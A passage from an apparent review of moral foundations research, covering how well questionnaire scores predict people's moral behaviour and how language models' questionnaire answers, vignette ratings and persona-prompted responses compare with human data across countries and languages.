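Foundation scores may be less changeable than the twin study suggests. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement of Moral Foundations*, measured the scores of 237 Americans before and after the pandemic began. They expected the threat to raise the scores, but found no systematic change in any foundation. But these are averages, so individual scores could still have moved in opposite directions.

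Experiments can test the direction of causation more directly. *A moral house divided* reports, from three studies, that strengthening people's support for strict parenting shifted their politics to the right, while strengthening their support for nurturing parenting shifted their politics to the left. Influencing people's politics did not change their family morality in the same way. These results show that moral beliefs can affect politics. They don't show that foundation scores do, because the studies tested a different theory, the linguist George Lakoff's idea that people think of the nation as a family.

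*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* reports a 2025 experiment on nine moral stances. Respondents who read a few sentences matched to the foundations they supported moved toward the stance by about five points on average, a small change relative to the scale. Arguments from any foundation persuaded conservatives, while only individualizing arguments persuaded liberals. People's moral concerns thus seem to affect which arguments persuade them, even if politics shaped those concerns. This could help explain how opinion on an issue such as gay marriage can change quickly without a matching change in foundation scores, since people may hear new arguments that appeal to concerns they already had.

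The direction of causation matters more for explaining a person's views than for predicting them. If politics shapes both a woman's purity score and her view on abortion, then purity doesn't explain the view, and lowering her score would not change it. A researcher who knows only her score could still use it to predict her view, because it indicates something about her politics.

Still, if politics drives both the purity score and policy views, a researcher who already has a good measure of politics would gain little from the score. Koleva and colleagues found that foundation scores improve prediction beyond ideology, but their finding doesn't rule this out, because they measured ideology by having people rate themselves from very liberal to very conservative. Suppose politics fully accounts for the link between a foundation score and a policy view, and correlates at 0.6 with the score and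 at 0.7 with the view. If the ideology question has a reliability of 0.7, adding the foundation score will still raise explained variance by about 2 percentage points, because the score makes up for noise in that question. The increase is useful for prediction, but it would be wrong to attribute it to moral intuition.

Reverse causation would also limit how well predictions carry over to other times and groups. A profile measured before someone changed parties might be out of date, and a formula fitted to politically engaged Americans could fail in groups whose politics and foundation scores are less closely linked.

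### Everyday conduct

People can act against even their strongest opinions. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* cites research in which some people who opposed abortion helped a friend or relative seeking one. Loyalty or compassion may have outweighed their principle, or they may have seen the situation as an exception.

van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior in Everyday Life?*, describe four stages between a value and an act. A person has to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, judge what is right, form the intention to do it, and then carry it out. Habit, cost or a competing value can interfere at any stage. If each stage depends only on the one before, the correlations multiply. For example, an R² of 0.1 for a single verdict corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. If verdicts correlate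 at 0.6 with intentions, and intentions at 0.6 with behavior, the profile's correlation with behavior is 0.32 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.12, and R² is only about 0.01.

Their three Dutch studies found similarly weak results. In the first, 2,320 members of a national survey panel rated the relevance of three care and three fairness considerations from the MFQ, which the team combined into one individualizing score. The score did not significantly predict whether people volunteered for humanitarian, environmental, religious and similar organizations, or how many hours they spent caring informally for others. Adding the score to gender, age and education raised the explained variance in informal care from 1.6 to 1.7 percent.

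The second study, of 1,396 people in May 2020, used a different questionnaire, based on the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Its scores for group loyalty, reciprocity, deference and fairness explained an additional 1.8 percentage points of the variance in hygiene during the pandemic, 1.3 in not visiting vulnerable people, and 2.7 in social distancing. The four scales had low internal consistency (alphas between 0.49 and 0.61), which probably weakened the measured associations, though entering the 12 items separately gave similar results.

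In the third study, the team compared the individualizing score with a score based on six statements about animals, such as "I feel a strong emotional bond with animals." The 2,379 participants had reported how often they ate meat substitutes and on how many of the last 28 days they had eaten chicken. The table shows the percentage of variance explained as the team added each score.

| Predictors | Meat substitutes | Chicken |
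|---|---|---|
| Gender, age and education | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Plus general care and fairness | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Plus care and fairness toward animals | 9.9% | 2.1% |

The animal score was a better predictor than the general one, but it explained only about 10 percent of the variance in eating meat substitutes. Once it was in the model, the general score no longer predicted how often people ate them, possibly because some people who care about suffering in general don't extend that concern to animals. The animal score hardly predicted chicken consumption, but that is an imperfect measure of moral conduct, because someone who stops eating chicken may eat beef instead.

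Tailoring has the same drawback as political items in the MFQ. Questions closer to the behavior should predict it better, but they reveal less about why people behave as they do. Asking people whether they are vegetarians, for example, would probably predict meat eating even better, but it would show almost nothing about their morality.

The two studies that used the MFQ left out loyalty, authority and purity, and behavior was self-reported in all the studies. A strength of those two is that participants answered the moral questions and the questions about behavior in separate surveys, weeks or months apart. When people answer both in one sitting, they may adjust their reports to match the values they have just stated, which inflates the correlation. Earlier research that van den Berg and colleagues reviewed, much of it on other kinds of moral behavior, found correlations of at most 0.2 to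 0.3 between general moral values and specific conduct. Correlations of that size explain 4 to 9 percent of the variance, somewhat less than a profile explains in ratings of a typical single vignette.

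## Whether a language model's questionnaire answers match its own case ratings

A language model can fill in the MFQ and rate the same vignettes that people rate, so researchers can test whether its questionnaire answers predict its ratings. If they don't give the model an identity or a profile to adopt, its answers reflect its ordinary training. The main difficulty is that a study of 400 people yields 400 profiles, whereas one model has a single typical profile with some random variation when the questions are repeated.

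### The test of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1

In an early test, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues repeated Clifford and colleagues' regressions with runs of a model in place of people (*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, 2024). In each run, a model answered the MFQ and rated 68 vignettes in one conversation, replying only with numbers. Half of the runs began with the MFQ and half with the vignettes, and the team shuffled the items every time. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word or number, to 1.2 for GPT-4 and 0.85 for Claude 2.1, so the answers varied between runs.

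The team planned 200 runs for each of four models. Llama 2 exceeded its length limit by repeating the items too wordily, and Gemini Pro produced only three usable sets of answers. That left GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both since replaced. The paper lists 158 valid runs for Claude and 189 for GPT-4, but its text describes discarding 18 of GPT-4's 200 runs, which would leave 182, and its adjusted R² values are consistent with 182.

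Alpha here measures whether a run that scores high on one care item also scores high on the others. GPT-4's average alpha across the foundations was 0.81 for the MFQ and 0.72 for the vignettes. Claude's averages were 0.46 and 0.91, and the human averages were 0.74 and 0.87. The next table shows how much of the variance in vignette ratings the five MFQ scores explained. Its last row gives the average R² expected if the scores were unrelated to the ratings.

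| Vignettes | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 | Americans (Clifford and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care, emotional | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Care, physical | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Fairness | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Liberty | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Loyalty | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Authority | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Purity | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Unrelated numbers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The questionnaire score for a foundation significantly predicted ratings of the matching vignettes only for loyalty in GPT-4 and purity in Claude. Claude's purity score also predicted its ratings of all six other groups of vignettes, which looks more like general harshness than a concern for purity.

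Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models were hypocrites. They call an answer hypocritical if it endorses a value in the abstract but conflicts with it in a concrete case. An example is a person who says that unfairness is highly relevant to right and wrong, but sees nothing wrong with copying a classmate's exam answers or taking a shortcut to win a marathon.

### Why a low R² doesn't establish hypocrisy

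The regressions don't test for hypocrisy, such as a high fairness score paired with low ratings of cheating. Suppose that in run r, model m has a questionnaire score of S_m + s_mr and an average vignette rating of V_m + v_mr, where S_m and V_m are the model's long-run averages and s_mr and v_mr are that run's departures from them. In a regression on runs of one model, S_m and V_m are constant, so R² depends only on how closely the departures move together.

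A model could average 4.6 out of 5 on fairness and rate the wrongness of cheating at 4.5 out of 5, with small, unrelated fluctuations in both scores across runs. Its R² would be about 0, even though it condemned cheating in every run. A second model could also average 4.6 on fairness but rate cheating at only 1.3, with the two scores rising and falling together. Its R² would be close to 1, even though, like Alex, it endorsed fairness but barely condemned cheating. To find which model's ratings contradict its questionnaire answers, a researcher would have to compare the averages, which the regressions leave out.

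Repeated runs of one model are also a poor substitute for different people. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* compares them to asking the same participant the same question again. If Anna took both tests 158 times, her loyalty score might vary between 1.9 and 2.1. Those small changes might not predict her case ratings at all, even if her low average explained why she is more lenient than Ben about disloyalty.

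Pseudoreplication means counting such repeated measurements as independent cases, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the term to treating a model's responses as separate participants. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that fresh runs can be independent draws from one model's possible answers without being independent in the way that different people are. The 158 runs are thus a reasonable sample of what Claude 2.1 does under this prompt, but they count as only one respondent when the question is how respondents with different values differ.

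Chance accounts for some of the explained variance too. With p predictors and n runs, unrelated numbers give an average R² of

p / (n − 1),

which is 5/157, or 0.03, for Claude. GPT-4's seven R² values average 0.036, barely above its chance level of 0.028, and none of its regressions is statistically significant as a whole. Claude's average 0.068, and four of its seven regressions are significant. So Claude's runs do show a weak link between the two instruments, while GPT-4's show almost none.

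Some of the variation between runs was systematic. If each answer varied independently, alpha would be close to 0, but Claude's alpha for the vignettes was 0.91, which means that some runs were consistently harsher than others on a whole group of wrongs. This may be because a model writes its ratings as a list and each number becomes part of the text it continues from, so harsh early ratings could make the later ones harsher. Whatever the cause, there were consistent differences to predict. With alphas of 0.46 and 0.91, the usual ceiling on the correlation for Claude is √(0.46 × 0.91), or 0.65, and GPT-4's is 0.76. Unreliable scores alone therefore can't explain R² values this low.

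The results show only that when one of these models happened to put more weight than usual on a foundation, it didn't reliably judge the matching wrongs more harshly, even in the same conversation. Nunes and colleagues defend treating runs as participants partly because people use chatbots in separate conversations, and this finding does matter to a user who asks a chatbot about its principles and then about a case. The finding is also a good reason not to use repeated runs as stand-ins for human participants, whose scores on the two instruments are clearly related. But it doesn't show that either model's usual principles contradict its usual verdicts.

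Two other comparisons would address that question more directly. One is across many models, to see whether those with higher average loyalty scores rate disloyalty more harshly. The other is within a single model, to see whether its harshest ratings go to violations of the foundations it rates highly on the questionnaire. The second comparison needs a human baseline because the vignettes aren't equally severe. Whatever its purity score, a model might rate the purity vignettes more harshly simply because eating pizza off a corpse is worse than jumping a line.

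### How models' average verdicts differ from people's

For *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Peter Kirgis collected ratings of 116 vignettes from 21 models made by six companies. He sent each vignette in a separate request so that earlier ratings could not influence later ones. He averaged ten answers per vignette for most models, but for some he could instead use the probabilities the model assigned to its three most likely answers. He compared the results with the average ratings that Clifford and colleagues published in 2015.

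The models ranked the kinds of wrongs roughly as people did. The largest difference was on loyalty violations, which the models rated less severely than people did. On average, the models also rated authority and purity violations less severely, and care, fairness and liberty violations more severely. This resembles the pattern that moral foundations theory associates with liberals.

For most companies, the larger and more capable of each company's models were further from the human baseline. They gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. More capable models also tend to be newer, so changes in training, rather than capability itself, could explain this. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train models to value. For example, an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year is disloyal but may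 be telling the truth.

Kirgis describes the human baseline as nationally representative, but Clifford and colleagues selected their vignettes with raters aged 18 to 40. The raters' ages, or the ten years between the human and model ratings, could account for some of the gap.

A second study, *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026), tested how stable such verdicts are. Six models read 90 vignettes on their public chat pages, in five rounds with different orders. They rated each act from 0 to 4 and justified the rating in one sentence. Fairness violations received the highest average rating, 2.86, and loyalty violations the lowest, 1.50.

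The original American raters also gave loyalty violations the lowest average rating, 2.0, so low ratings are partly due to the vignettes themselves. The half-point gap between the models and the Americans is more informative and agrees with Kirgis's result, although the two groups rated somewhat different sets of vignettes.

The next table shows how much more harshly each model judged individualizing violations than binding ones. The other columns show stability, the share of the variance in one round's ratings that comes from differences between vignettes that persist across rounds. A value of 1 would mean the model distinguished between the vignettes in the same way every round.

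| Model | Individualizing minus binding | Stability, all vignettes | Stability, loyalty | Stability, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Mistral | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Grok 3 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Most of the models ranked the acts fairly consistently from one round to the next. The exception was Gemini on loyalty, where a vignette's rating in one round barely predicted its rating in the next. Even a questionnaire score that accurately measured Gemini's principles could not predict how it would rate one loyalty case relative to another. The models were told in the opening prompt that their answers should reflect consistent moral reasoning, which may have made the others look steadier than they usually are.

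After each round, the team asked the models to describe their own politics and religion. Of the 30 answers on each topic, 21 were politically progressive and 24 were secular humanist. These labels fit the models' emphasis on care and fairness. But they are weak evidence that self-descriptions predict verdicts, because the models were instructed to summarize the justifications they had just written.

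A model's stated political orientation can also depend on the order of the answer options. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, researchers asked the older GPT-3.5 for its political orientation in more than 1,000 runs. It chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6 percent of runs when that option came last. When the researchers reversed the list, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3 percent. Near-perfect agreement between runs can therefore result from the order of the options rather than a lasting view.

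Neither Kirgis nor Oliver and colleagues gave the models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Oliver and colleagues cite earlier work in which models scored high on care and fairness, so models' stated priorities roughly agree with their case ratings. But politically moderate Americans also score higher on care and fairness, so this agreement may only reflect widely shared priorities. It doesn't show that differences between models' questionnaire answers predict differences in their case ratings.

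### Whether models rank wrongs consistently

An average can also make a model's verdicts look more orderly than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two vignettes was morally worse. They compared seven kinds of violation, with care split into emotional and physical, for a total of 21 pairs. They repeated these pairs with six sets of vignettes, from the most to the least severe, and presented every pair in both orders. They recorded the probability that the model's first output would be "1" or "2" instead of sampling answers.

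The team then tested for transitivity. If a model picks A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it must also pick A as worse than C for a single ranking to fit its choices. Five models, six sets and two orders gave 60 collections of 21 choices. In 36 of them, the model's favored answers fitted a single ranking of the seven violations. In only eight of these, the model also gave the favored answer a probability of at least 90 percent in every pair. Six of the eight came from GPT-5.2.

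The answers fit a ranking in 36 of 60 collections, which Wasson and colleagues present as partial and unstable structure. That is far better than chance, so the models clearly did distinguish between the vignettes. Seven violations have 7! = 5,040 possible rankings, while 21 two-way choices can come out in 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways. A model choosing at random would produce answers that fit some ranking only 0.24 percent of the time, or about once in 400 collections.

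Presentation order is a more serious problem, because no profile can predict a verdict that depends on which vignette comes first. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the first and second vignette in every pair changed either the ranking or the places where no ranking fitted. Many of these changes could be small, since a flip in one close pair is enough to count. Others were large. In one set, the swap moved physical harm from the worst of seven violations to the second-mildest in Grok's ranking.

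When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all sets and orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Physical harm came first and disloyalty last, as they do for most people. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. The researchers call this an artifact of aggregation.

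That description seems too strong. Averaging over both orders sensibly cancels a preference for the first or second position, and different vignettes should produce different rankings because some describe worse violations than others of the same kind. The averaged ranking may fairly summarize a model's general tendencies, but it predicts a particular choice poorly, much as a person's profile predicts their average rating of many vignettes better than their rating of one. Physical harm may also rank first because of the vignettes used, since people had rated the physical-harm vignettes as more severe than the loyalty vignettes in all six sets.

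The team needed the probabilities of the models' first output, so it switched off their reasoning, the text that many current models write before answering. Models that reason first might be more consistent.

The wording of the question can change which foundation seems to matter most. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which of two described people was morally better. They used 229 good and bad acts and turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Acts related to authority had the highest average rating in eight of the ten models, and acts related to purity had the lowest in all ten.

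This doesn't contradict the finding that models are lenient about disobedience. A high rating means a person who did the act seems better, and the averages depend on how many good and bad acts each foundation includes. The differences were also small. The 47-point gap between authority and purity implies that an average authority act would win about 57 percent of comparisons with an average purity act.

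A model's ratings of simple cases were good predictors of its ratings of slightly more complicated ones. When Zhang and colleagues described each person by two acts, the sum of the acts' separate ratings explained 73 percent of the variance in how the models rated the people. That figure describes differences between cases rather than respondents. The sum does not explain one regular pattern, which is that all ten models preferred people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong to people with two minor virtues, even when the totals were nearly equal.

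### Stated values and choices in everyday scenarios

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared average profiles with average choices, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values rather than moral foundations theory. Schwartz distinguishes ten values, such as benevolence, security, power and tradition. Some resemble moral foundations, but others, such as achievement and hedonism, are not specifically moral. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read 40 short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them.

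The team collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, about subjects such as work, money and relationships. Two models wrote an action for each of the ten values in every situation, and the team arranged the actions into 15,000 questions with four options each. In one example, a mother learns that her former partner will take their three-year-old son to a party at his new girlfriend's house, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. She can insist on being consulted, propose a meeting about the agreement, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind the father of family traditions. Two experts asked to find the action that matched a given value were right 91 percent of the time.

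Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the questionnaire and the scenarios. Fifty-five Americans also answered them, and 47 passed the attention checks. Each person answered about 107 different scenarios. For each value, the team calculated how often a respondent chose the matching action. Someone choosing at random would do so 10 percent of the time.

Across the ten values, average questionnaire scores correlated with average choices at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Huang and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. People's stated values didn't match their choices much better than the models' did, which weakens the charge that models are hypocritical. Both correlations are very uncertain because each is based on only ten values. If we treat the ten as a random sample, the 95 percent interval for the models' correlation runs from about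 −0.39 to 0.79, so we can't tell from these data whether models or people are more consistent.

The models made almost the same choices, with a correlation of 0.99 or higher between any two of them, whereas correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. How often the average model chose each value relative to the others also correlated at 0.99 with how often the average person did. Gemini's questionnaire answers differed noticeably from those of the other models, correlating with them at 0.70 on average, but its choices were almost the same as theirs.

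One explanation is that some options are better advice than others. Most respondents would probably tell the mother to propose a meeting, whichever value that action represents and however they scored on it. A low correlation would then mean that the situation determined the choice, not that the models failed to act on their values. The scenarios therefore have the same problem as vignettes that nearly everyone judges alike.

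The models' questionnaire scores were also less stable than their scenario choices. When the team reworded the instructions, the questionnaire scores varied by 9.3 percent relative to their average, compared with 2.5 percent for the scenario choices. Some of the mismatch may come from how a model answers questions about itself. People's answers varied too, and they gave the same answer to a repeated scenario 69 percent of the time.

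### Comparisons across many models

Several studies from 2026 compared dozens of models, which avoids treating runs of one model as if they were different people. These studies measured personality and conversational habits, so they are indirect evidence about moral foundations.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether questionnaires predict models' behavior poorly because they were written for humans. He wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing too many requests, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers formed five reliable scales. He then had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The scales' average correlation with these ratings was 0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40. A questionnaire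 designed for models can therefore be reliable and still be a poor predictor of how people rate their writing.

Scenarios built directly from the questionnaire statements didn't solve the problem. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' self-descriptions on four personality traits with their answers in matching situations. Models that claimed more of a trait often didn't show more of it. Some mismatches are reasonable, however. A model may say that it would recommend putting another person's view first, then advise against doing so when that view is harmful. The MFQ's general statements also leave out such exceptions.

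Models' questionnaire scores may also differ for reasons other than their moral views. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance between models' scores. That dimension partly reflected how readily a model claimed to have feelings and bodily experiences, and partly how far it gave socially desirable answers. This could distort scores on the MFQ-2, in which respondents report whether certain behavior upsets them. A model that denies being upset by anything would score lower, yet it might judge other people's wrongs as harshly as any other model.

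A study comparing models' MFQ scores with their vignette ratings would also need many independent models. With the 21 models that Kirgis tested, a correlation between loyalty scores and ratings of disloyalty would have to exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant. Models from the same company gave similar ratings, so the threshold would be higher than that.

More specific questions can predict a model's behavior better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, studied 11 models and, like Nunes and colleagues, looked for correlations across variations of each model. They varied the temperature, the random seed and the instructions, and asked the models to consider opposite policies, such as cautious and risky play in a card game. Some questions covered broad personality traits, while others asked about the exact behavior that followed,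 such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully.

In the same conversation, the specific questions correlated with behavior at 0.40 on average across tasks measuring risk-taking, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy (here, giving in to other people's opinions). The most predictive personality traits correlated at only 0.06 to 0.07. When the team included a fourth task on implicit bias, results for individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

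Kocielnik and colleagues then asked the questions and tested the behavior in separate conversations. The correlation held for honesty but fell sharply for sycophancy. Models tended to adopt whichever policy the researchers asked them to evaluate, so part of the original correlation probably came from text still in the model's context. A chatbot that follows its stated principles in one conversation may not do so in the next.

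The mismatch between broad questionnaire items and specific cases may help explain the low R² values for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which also answered both instruments in one conversation. An MFQ loyalty score covers love of country, family and teamwork, but not employees who joke with competitors. A model's answer to how wrong it is to embarrass one's employer would probably predict its rating of the employee better, just as questions about animals predicted people's use of meat substitutes better than questions about care in general.

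## Whether a model told to speak for a group gives that group's questionnaire answers

A model without an assigned identity has one typical foundation profile, which is of little use for simulating Chinese respondents or American conservatives. Researchers therefore usually give the model an identity with a persona prompt, a short instruction that can be as brief as "You are from China". The model then rates the questionnaire items, usually many times, and researchers average its ratings for each foundation and compare them with the group's averages.

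Some researchers skip the role-play and ask the model to estimate how an average member of the group would answer. A model could do well at one task and badly at the other. For example, it might estimate a country's purity score accurately but give answers that don't match that score when it role-plays someone from the country.

Researchers also measure closeness in different ways. One measure adds up the gaps between the model's score m and the group's average h on each foundation:

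distance = Σ_f |m_f − h_f|.

Another measure of agreement is the correlation between the model's item ratings and a person's. If a model rated every MFQ item exactly one point lower than a group did, the distance would be 5 but the correlation would be perfect. This is because the distance also reflects how morally concerned a group is overall, while the correlation reflects only its priorities.

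### Early work with political identities

Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, gave models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families 3,000 short scenarios. Each prompt named a political identity, liberal or conservative, and told the model whether to call the act moral or immoral. Simmons used three dictionaries to count the words associated with each foundation in the models' explanations. The liberal and conservative versions differed in the direction moral foundations theory predicts in 49 of 60 combinations of model, dictionary and foundation. In the other 11, the difference was smaller than one percentage point. Because the prompts dictated the verdicts, the experiment shows only how the models justified a given verdict in a group's name.

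In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) used the MFQ instead of word counts. They gave each item 50 times to several versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM, kept the most common answer, and compared the scores with those of liberals, moderates and conservatives in three human datasets. Without a persona, the GPT-3 version DaVinci2 scored closest to conservatives in an anonymous internet sample. Its distance from them was 1.23, or about 0.25 points per foundation, compared with 4.03 from liberals in the same sample.

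When prompted with "You are politically liberal", DaVinci2 produced the high care and fairness scores typical of liberals. But the conservative version of the prompt moved its scores further from those of real conservatives than they had been with no persona. It lowered the fairness score, although human conservatives care a lot about fairness. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training text.

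They also ran an early test of whether prompting a model to emphasize a moral foundation changes its behavior. For each foundation, they tried various sentences and kept the one that most raised that foundation's score relative to the others. They then prompted DaVinci2 with one of these sentences or with a political identity, and had someone ask it in conversation to donate to Save the Children. If it agreed, it chose an amount between $10 and $250. The table shows the average donation over 20 runs per prompt.

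| What the prompt raised or named | Prompt | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | $145 |
| Purity | "You believe that some people are more important than others." | $112 |
| Fairness | "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | $108 |
| Authority | "You believe in traditional roles." | $98 |
| Liberal identity | "You are politically liberal." | $96 |
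| Nothing | No prompt | $93 |
| Care | "You do not like to cause harm." | $88 |
| Moderate identity | "You are politically moderate." | $79 |
| Conservative identity | "You are politically conservative." | $24 |

The care prompt produced donations 39 percent smaller than the loyalty prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that differences in foundation scores are associated with differences in behavior. The prompts clearly changed the donations, but the foundations may not be the reason. The loyalty prompt mentions sacrificing oneself, which encourages generosity whatever its effect on the loyalty score, and the care prompt's "You do not like to cause harm" gives no reason to help anyone. The loyalty prompt also produced the largest donations, while the conservative identity produced the smallest, although conservatives tend to score higher on loyalty. A stronger test would use several wordings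 of each foundation's prompt and check whether donations rise with that foundation's score.

### American and Chinese personas

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the MFQ-2 to ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Each model answered in English and in Chinese, with an American persona, a Chinese persona ("You are from China") or no persona, 20 times in each condition. The researchers compared the average answers with those of 515 Americans and 517 Chinese people in data from Atari and colleagues. They first rescaled each respondent's 36 ratings to have the same average and spread, so their similarity measure is equivalent to a correlation.

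All 20 models answered more like the American participants than the Chinese ones. With no persona, and with each nationality compared in its own language, average similarity was 0.175 higher for the Americans. A model's country of origin made almost no difference. A persona that matched the participant's nationality raised similarity by only 0.014 over a mismatched one, and matching the language raised it by 0.017. Based on these figures, switching a model from English and an American persona to Chinese and a Chinese persona would reduce the gap from about 0.21 to 0.14.

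Care was the main source of the gap. When Haslett and colleagues left out the six care items, the gap shrank by 0.056, or about a third. The models and the Americans rated these items higher than any others, while the Chinese participants gave them average ratings. The team suggests that companies may have raised the models' ratings by training them to be harmless, since the care items measure something close to avoiding harm.

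But the gap of 0.175 probably overstates the American slant. The Chinese participants' average was itself slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, probably because the Chinese participants differed more from each other, which lowers a typical person's correlation with any average. A model that reproduced the Chinese average perfectly would therefore have looked slightly American too. Haslett and colleagues found that the gap was much larger for every model than for the Chinese average, so the slant is real, but comparing each model's average with each country's average would better show its size.

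### Personas for 19 countries

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave six models brief national personas for 19 countries and ran the MFQ-2 50 times for each country and model. The models were a small and a large version each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Münker concludes that models understate moral differences between countries and represent Western countries better than others.

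The paper's results only partly support this. Its description of the MFQ-2 lists fairness and liberty among the six foundations, but the questionnaire in its appendix measures equality and proportionality instead. This appears to be a slip in the text, since the results use the correct names. More seriously, some of the reported average gaps between models and people exceed 4, including one of 4.79. Two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4, so these figures can't be average gaps.

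If the figures at least rank the countries correctly, they contradict the conclusion about Western countries. The average gap from the human answers is 1.42 for the five African countries and 1.57 for the five European ones. Japan has by far the largest gap, at 2.97.

Münker also tested whether the persona affected the answers to each item. Of the 202 tests that produced a result, 143 were significant at the usual 5 percent level, although Münker describes most results as non-significant. Of the 59 exceptions, 33 came from one model, Mistral 7B. The personas therefore usually changed the answers, but these tests don't measure whether they brought them closer to real people's. Average profiles give better evidence of flattening. Those of Llama 3.1 8B's country personas differed less from each other than those of the human samples did, especially on loyalty and authority.

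### Changing the language

A researcher can also ask the questions in a country's language, without naming the country, and see whether the model's answers change. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, 100 times per language, without assigning a persona. The models scored higher on care, loyalty and purity in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. GPT-4o-mini's care score averaged 4.64 in the first group of languages and 4.27 in the second, while Mistral NeMo's averaged 3.97 and 3.13.

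Aksoy compared the models with 100 human respondents in each of six languages. The two GPT models' scores were generally closest to the human scores. GPT-3.5's scores for loyalty and proportionality did not differ significantly from the human scores, nor did GPT-4o-mini's for loyalty and authority. But these tests pooled the languages, so a score that was too high in French could have offset one that was too low in Arabic. When Aksoy looked at languages separately, the models' scores were further from the human scores in Arabic and Japanese than in English.

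A language is also an imprecise substitute for a nationality, because a model asked a question in Spanish could answer like someone from Spain or someone from Peru. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) reached a similar result with civic and moral questions from two large international surveys. Their model's answers varied with the language, but not in the way that moral views differ between countries. The answers fitted Western countries best.

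### Estimates for 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), makes the largest comparison with human data. It uses MFQ-2 scores from 90,802 people in 48 countries, adjusted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. The team asked several GPT models how the average person in each country would rate each item, which produced 103,680 answers (Dolan 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). It ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro. The models were estimating other people's ratings, so the results don't show how they would have answered if given a national persona.

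For each country, the team measured the overall error as

√(Σ_f (m_f − h_f)²),

which gives extra weight to large misses on a single foundation. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and to underestimate equality and purity almost everywhere.

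To check whether English was responsible, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated moral concern in the non-Western populations. The main survey took place online, so its participants may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. If that makes their answers more Western, the models' estimates could be even further from the general population's answers.

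Haslett and colleagues could not have detected this general underestimation, because rescaling each respondent's ratings removes differences in overall moral concern. Like Zewail and colleagues, they found that the models emphasized care more than many populations do. But the inflated authority scores for Western countries don't fit a simple liberal bias.

Even without a persona, models have differed in which moral foundations they emphasize. *AI Psychometrics* found that a range of earlier models emphasized authority, loyalty and purity more than politically moderate Americans did, and that DaVinci2 also resembled conservatives. Kirgis found the opposite lean in more recent models' vignette ratings. A correction that works for one generation of models could therefore make the next generation less accurate.

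### Exaggerated differences between groups

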